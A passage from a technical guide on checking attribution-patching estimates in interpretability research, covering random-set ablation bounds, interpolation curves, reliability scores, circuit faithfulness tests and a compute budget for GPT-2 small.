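Suppose the researcher has measured the top 1,000 edges, leaving 31,491 unmeasured. The simplest way to look for false negatives is to measure a random sample of the remaining edges, say 500. If none has an effect above a chosen threshold, such effects must be rare, but some may still exist. If 187 of the remaining edges were above the threshold, a sample of 500 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including one particular edge, the researcher would have to sample 95% of the remaining edges.

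The sample is better for estimating the size of a typical error. An inequality that Zhang and colleagues use for their correction implies that, with at least 95% probability, the median error of 500 sampled edges lies between the 44th and 56th percentiles of all the errors. Drawing equally from groups of edges with similar estimates, as Guided-AP does, keeps the sample representative.

### Bounding the effects still missed

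To limit the size of the largest missed effect, Kramár and colleagues ablate many components at once. Their tests covered attention components and neurons, but the same procedure could work for edges:

1. Draw a prompt pair, and put each edge in a random set with probability *p*. They used 0.01 or 0.03 because larger values consistently did worse.
2. Ablate the whole set together and record the change in the metric.
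3. Repeat many times with new sets.
4. For each edge, take the average change in the runs that ablated it and subtract the average in the runs that did not.

If effects are additive, the other edges contribute equally to both averages, so the difference *D* estimates this edge's effect. Every run provides information about every edge.

The next step is a statistical test. The usual null hypothesis is that an effect is zero, but here the aim is to rule out a large effect. The null hypothesis is therefore that the edge's effect is at least θ in size. Welch's *t*-test, which allows the two groups of runs to have different variances, uses

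$$t = \frac{\theta - |D|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}$$

where $n_+$ and $s_+$ are the number of runs that ablated the edge and the standard deviation of their results, and $n_-$ and $s_-$ are the same for the other runs. A large *t* is evidence against an effect as large as θ.

Here is an example with only eight runs:

| Runs | Changes in the metric | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
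| Edge ablated | 0.26, 0.30, 0.34, 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.052 |
| Edge left alone | 0.18, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.052 |

The difference is 0.08 and its standard error is 0.0365. For θ = 0.2, *t* is 3.29. With six degrees of freedom, that gives a *p*-value of about 0.008, so an effect of 0.2 is unlikely. The smallest θ that the test rejects at the 5% level is 0.08 + 1.943 × 0.0365, or 0.151. The researcher can therefore be 95% confident that the edge's effect is smaller than 0.151.

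The bound for a group of edges is the largest of their individual bounds. It needs no correction for the number of edges, because it can be wrong only if the test fails for the edge with the largest effect. But a larger group usually has a looser bound. Among 31,491 edges with no effect, the largest difference would be about 4.3 standard errors from zero by chance alone. Adding the usual 1.65 standard errors gives a group bound of about 6.

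On a single prompt pair with additive effects, the standard error is roughly √(*S*/*N*), where *S* is the sum of all the squared effects and *N* is the number of runs, and it does not depend on *p*. If the 31,491 edges had a root-mean-square effect of 0.003, 10,000 runs would give a standard error of 0.0053 and a group bound of about 0.03. Halving the bound would take four times as many runs. Leaving the measured top edges out of the random sets reduces the error, because their large effects would increase *S*. Differences between prompt pairs add further noise.

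Interactions are a more serious problem. Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, the estimate for one component is off by *p* times the sum of its interactions with all the others. In the two-edge tanh example, the exact effect of removing one edge is −0.0899 and the interaction is −0.815, so with *p* = 0.01 the expected estimate is close, at −0.098. But an edge in GPT-2 small can interact with thousands of others. If its interactions with 31,490 other edges averaged 0.0003, the estimate would be off by 0.09, three times the bound of 0.03. Repeating the procedure with *p* = 0.005 should halve this error, so a large shift in the estimates would suggest that interactions matter.

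Kramár and colleagues applied the test in Pythia-12B to components that AtP\* ranked outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair, the bound settled fairly early at the size of the largest actual false negative. On a set of prompt pairs with no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they added runs. The test assumes that the results are roughly normally distributed and not skewed, which they found was usually true. They suggest that resampling the results could be more reliable but would take more computation.

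### Reading an interpolation curve

For an edge with a doubtful estimate, a researcher can move the value it carries gradually from clean to ablated and plot the metric, as Syed and colleagues did for their outliers. With λ running from 0 to 1, the edge carries

$$z_u(x) + \lambda\,\big(z_u(x') - z_u(x)\big)$$

while all the other edges out of *u* keep their clean values. The slope at λ = 0 gives the linear estimate, and the point at λ = 1 gives the exact effect. Each point takes one forward pass. The final point is enough to replace the estimate, so the rest of the curve is only worth plotting to find out why the estimate was wrong.

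The table shows how far the output has changed at each stage in four earlier examples. The last column gives the reliability score, which is the size of the quadratic term relative to the linear estimate.

| Example | Linear estimate | 25% | 50% | 75% | Exact effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two redundant edges into a tanh | −0.015 | −0.005 | −0.017 | −0.041 | −0.090 | 1.5 |
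| Saturated attention, score difference 6 to −1 | −0.017 | −0.012 | −0.073 | −0.318 | −0.729 | 3.5 |
| Evenly split attention, score difference 0 to −6 | −1.5 | −0.318 | −0.453 | −0.489 | −0.498 | 0 |
| GELU neuron, input −1 to 1 | −0.167 | +0.004 | +0.159 | +0.504 | +1.000 | 2.9 |

A curve that starts flat and then falls, as in the first two rows, indicates saturation and an underestimate. A curve that starts steep and levels off, like those for Syed and colleagues' outliers, indicates an overestimate. If the curve reverses direction, the estimate may have the wrong sign. The GELU neuron's output falls by 0.011 over the first tenth of the way before it rises. The five points in the table miss this dip, but extra points near the clean end would show it.

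Plotting each prompt separately is also useful, because averaging can hide abrupt changes. If a head switches its attention abruptly at a different value of λ on each prompt, the average curve could be almost straight even though the slope at the clean end is zero on every prompt.

### Flagging estimates with the reliability score

To use the curves, a researcher has to know which edges are doubtful. Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could identify them in a sample of 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons from Pythia-410M. They counted an error as large if it exceeded 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with large errors. Only 36% of the flagged components had large errors.

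These percentages imply about 1,440 flagged components, of which roughly 520 had large errors and 920 did not. Among the 2,160 unflagged components, about 64, or 3%, had large errors, compared with 16% of the whole sample. A low score is therefore fairly good evidence that an estimate is not badly wrong. Because most flagged components did not have large errors, a high score is only a reason to check the estimate.

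Zhang and Wang also report an area under the curve of 0.70, which is hard to reconcile with their figures at the 0.3 threshold. The area is the chance that a component with a large error scores higher than one without. The threshold figures would give an area of about 0.79 if the scores ordered components no better than chance within the flagged group and within the unflagged group. For the area to be 0.70, the ordering within these groups would have to be worse than chance.

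The score worked much better when the components were divided into quarters by the size of the activation change. Outside the quarter with the smallest changes, the area was above 0.97 in every model tested. Dividing them by their exact effects gave the same result. Flags on edges that carry very small changes therefore deserve less trust.

The share of flagged components can also vary greatly. In a separate analysis of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. They don't explain the difference, which may come from a different mix of heads and neurons.

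The score misses some errors, such as the one for evenly split attention in the table. The softmax curve has no curvature at its midpoint, so the score is zero even though the estimate is three times too large.

#### Selective correction

Zhang and Wang also use the score to decide which estimates to correct. For attention heads on IOI in GPT-2 small, they added the quadratic term only when the score was at least 0.1. This kept 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation. The error on the top five heads would be about 12.2%, compared with 12.0% after the full correction. Correcting randomly chosen heads did much worse.

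The estimated saving from correcting only flagged components probably leaves out the time needed to compute the scores that flag them. Calculating a component's score already requires its quadratic term, and adding that term to the estimate then takes almost no further computation. The timing estimate for GPT-2 small's edges has the same problem. Plain EAP takes 1.6 seconds and the full correction takes 5.8 seconds. The estimate for a selective correction that flags 7% of edges is 1.9 seconds, which is the time for EAP plus 7% of the difference.

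The score is more useful for choosing which edges to measure exactly or to correct in several steps. Computing a separate Hessian product for each edge can take longer than ablating the edges, so it is more practical to compute one product shared by all of them. The shared product includes interactions between edges, so the resulting scores should only be used to decide which edges to check first.

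### Testing the circuit as a whole

To test the claim that a set of edges performs the task, a researcher has to ablate all the other edges together, because their joint effect can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and colleagues note that accurate estimates of separate effects from their own method do not imply a faithful circuit.

The test should use new prompts and the same type of ablation as the estimates. Researchers should also report faithfulness for individual prompts, because an average of 1 could come from a circuit that scores 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half. To check whether the model needs the circuit, they can ablate it and keep everything else. If the model can still do the task, the remaining edges contain another way of doing it.

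If the circuit is not faithful, a new backward pass with the edges outside it ablated gives a linear estimate of the benefit of restoring each one. These estimates can show which edges to restore, possibly including some that had little effect in the full model.

If the circuit is faithful but seems too large, ACDC can prune it. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the Docstring task, then ran ACDC on the edges EAP kept. The combination recovered the circuit found by hand better than EAP alone. Pruning 1,000 edges takes at most 1,000 edge tests, but it can't recover an important edge that EAP left out.

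### Repeating over prompts and settings

A circuit that passes all these tests on one set of prompts may still depend on details of that set. Zhang and Wang cite *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), a variance analysis of EAP-IG by Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, as evidence that results can be unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change.

For IOI, a simple test is to keep the sentences and change the names. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components with a real effect only for a particular name. Their IOI set used six names in 120 prompt pairs, so each name was the correct answer in 20 pairs. A component that changed the metric by 0.6 only when one name was correct would have an average effect of 0.1. In a set without that name, its effect would be zero.

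To judge how much the names in the prompts matter, the researcher needs to know how much circuits vary when the names aren't changed. Two random sets of 1,000 edges from GPT-2 small would share about 31, but a more useful baseline is the overlap between circuits found on two random halves of the original prompts. If the circuit found with new names overlaps the original circuit less than that, the circuit depends on the names.

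Resampling the prompt pairs shows how consistently each edge is selected, and it requires no further model runs if the researcher has stored the score for every pair. The researcher draws a new set of pairs with replacement, averages their scores and records which edges pass the cutoff, then repeats the process. For example, if an edge's scores over 100 pairs have a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the mean is 0.005. With a cutoff of 0.015, the edge would pass in about 84% of resamples.

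Resampling cannot reveal dependence on features that all the prompts share, such as the sentence template. It also doesn't test the choice of metric or ablation. Kramár and colleagues found that the ranking was not very sensitive to the metric, but that AtP\* did noticeably worse on IOI when they measured effects by denoising instead of noising. They had no satisfactory explanation for this.

To measure how far effects of opposite sign cancel within one set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues use a cancellation ratio:

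$$1 - \frac{\big|\sum_x \Delta(x)\big|}{\sum_x |\Delta(x)|}$$

The ratio is 0 if a component's effect always has the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel exactly. An edge with an effect of +0.3 on half the pairs and −0.1 on the other half has a ratio of 0.5.

### A compute budget for GPT-2 small

The table gives one possible plan, counting a backward pass as two forward passes. It leaves out the clean and corrupted runs needed for each new prompt pair.

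| Check | Plan | Forward passes | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear scores | 100 prompt pairs | 400 | These edges are worth checking first |
| Exact effects of top edges | 1,000 edges, 20 new pairs | 20,000 | These edges have effects of this size and sign |
| Random low-scoring edges | 500 edges, 20 pairs | 10,000 | Large effects are rare among the rest, and errors are typically this large |
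| Random sets of edges | 10,000 joint ablations | 10,000 | No missed average effect is larger than the bound, if interactions are small |
| Interpolation curves | 20 edges, 10 pairs, 9 points between the ends | 1,800 | These estimates fail for this reason |
| Reliability scores | One shared Hessian product for each of 100 pairs | About 1,100 | These estimates need checking sooner |
| Joint ablation | The circuit and its complement, 10 sizes, 100 new pairs | 2,000 | The circuit can do the task, and the rest of the model can or cannot |
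| New names and settings | Scores for five variations, 100 pairs each | 2,000 | The ranking does not depend on these choices |

The total is about 47,300 passes. Measuring every edge on 20 pairs would take about 650,000, and on 100 pairs about 3.2 million.

Measuring every edge may be practical for a model as small as GPT-2 small, although Syed and colleagues thought it required too much computation. Zhang and Wang computed linear scores for 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one L40S graphics processor, or about 4 milliseconds per forward pass. At that speed, the plan in the table would take about 3 minutes, and measuring every edge on 100 pairs would take 3.6 hours. Ablating single edges may be slower, but a researcher who needs exact effects should consider measuring them all.

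The time saved by selective checks grows quickly with model size. Zhang and Wang count 179,749 edges in Qwen2.5-0.5B and report 5.9 seconds for the same scoring step. By the same calculation, measuring every edge on 100 pairs would take about three days, while the plan in the table would take about 12 minutes.
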